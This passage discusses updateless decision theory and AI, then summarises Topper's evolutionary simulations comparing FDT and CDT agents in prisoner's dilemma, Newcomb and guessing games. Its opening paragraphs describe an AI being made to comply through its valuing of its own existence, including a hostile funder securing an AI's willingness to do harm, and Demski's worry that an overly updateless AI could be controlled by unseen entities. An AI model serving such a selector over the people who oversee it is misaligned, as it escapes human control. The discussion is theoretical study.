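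HonoreDB said the argument suggests "a truly marvelous hack" for making an AI want to fulfil its creators' intentions. The creators would build the AI only if they expected it to do as they wished, and the AI would comply in order to have existed. This works only if the AI is updateless and values its existence, and if the creators have worked through its decision. A hostile funder who selected an AI for its willingness to do harm could secure its compliance in the same way. One commenter feared being beholden to everything that had contributed to his existence, and another suggested a policy of refusing cruel parents, to discourage others from trying the same thing.

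The AI researcher Abram Demski describes the general risk in a comment on *policy selection solves most problems*. We may lose control of an AI to entities we don't think exist if it is too updateless, but it may miss opportunities to cooperate if it isn't updateless enough. Demski would prefer to follow human intuitions about which facts an AI should be updateless about. Its own existence doesn't seem to be one of them, since most people find it absurd to serve a selector who has already chosen.

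### What happens when decision theories compete

Selecting agents by their track record can favour certain decision theories without giving any agent a reason to serve the selector. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated populations in which higher payoffs make an agent more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce, another 1% die, and a further 0.1% switch to a random type.

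The first game is a prisoner's dilemma among 10,000 agents. Each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always defect, as CDT recommends, a third always cooperate, and a third use FDT. Before choosing, each agent gets a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation they can expect 6.8 per game, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they eventually take over the population. They also take over when defectors start with a large majority, as long as mutation keeps producing new FDT agents. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, the FDT agents always defect and only tie with the CDT agents.

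The second game is the version of Newcomb's problem with a visible prize. The large prize is 10,000 and the small one is 1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents 1,100. FDT dominates within 200 generations even if every agent starts out with CDT. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and random accuracies above 50%, and FDT quickly took over in three of the runs. By his formula, the two theories tie whenever two-boxing has the higher expected payoff, because FDT agents then two-box as well.

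FDT has a smaller advantage in the third game, where players guess a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two thirds of the average guess. FDT agents allow for other FDT agents guessing as they do, while CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate. Topper admits that leaving them out is a rather shallow model of how a CDT agent would reason about its own kind. FDT settles at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%.

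These results depend on Topper's assumptions that the agents can partly read each other and that the FDT agents know from the start which choices depend on their own procedure. The simulations also leave out the CDT agents that Schwarz would build, which care about others and so might cooperate. A causal decision theorist can accept every result, because, as *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* says, which kind of agent does best is a separate question from which choice is rational.

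A designer does have to choose what kind of agent to build, and that choice depends on Topper's assumption that the predictor reads the agents now playing. Suppose the predictor had instead filled the large box or left it empty, at even odds, before any of them existed. Agents that always leave the 1,000 behind when they see the large prize would average 5,500, and agents that always take everything would average 6,000, so the one-boxers would gradually die out. FDT agents that knew how the predictor worked would take both boxes and do as well as the CDT agents, but FDT agents that wrongly thought it had modeled their reasoning would die out with the one-boxers.
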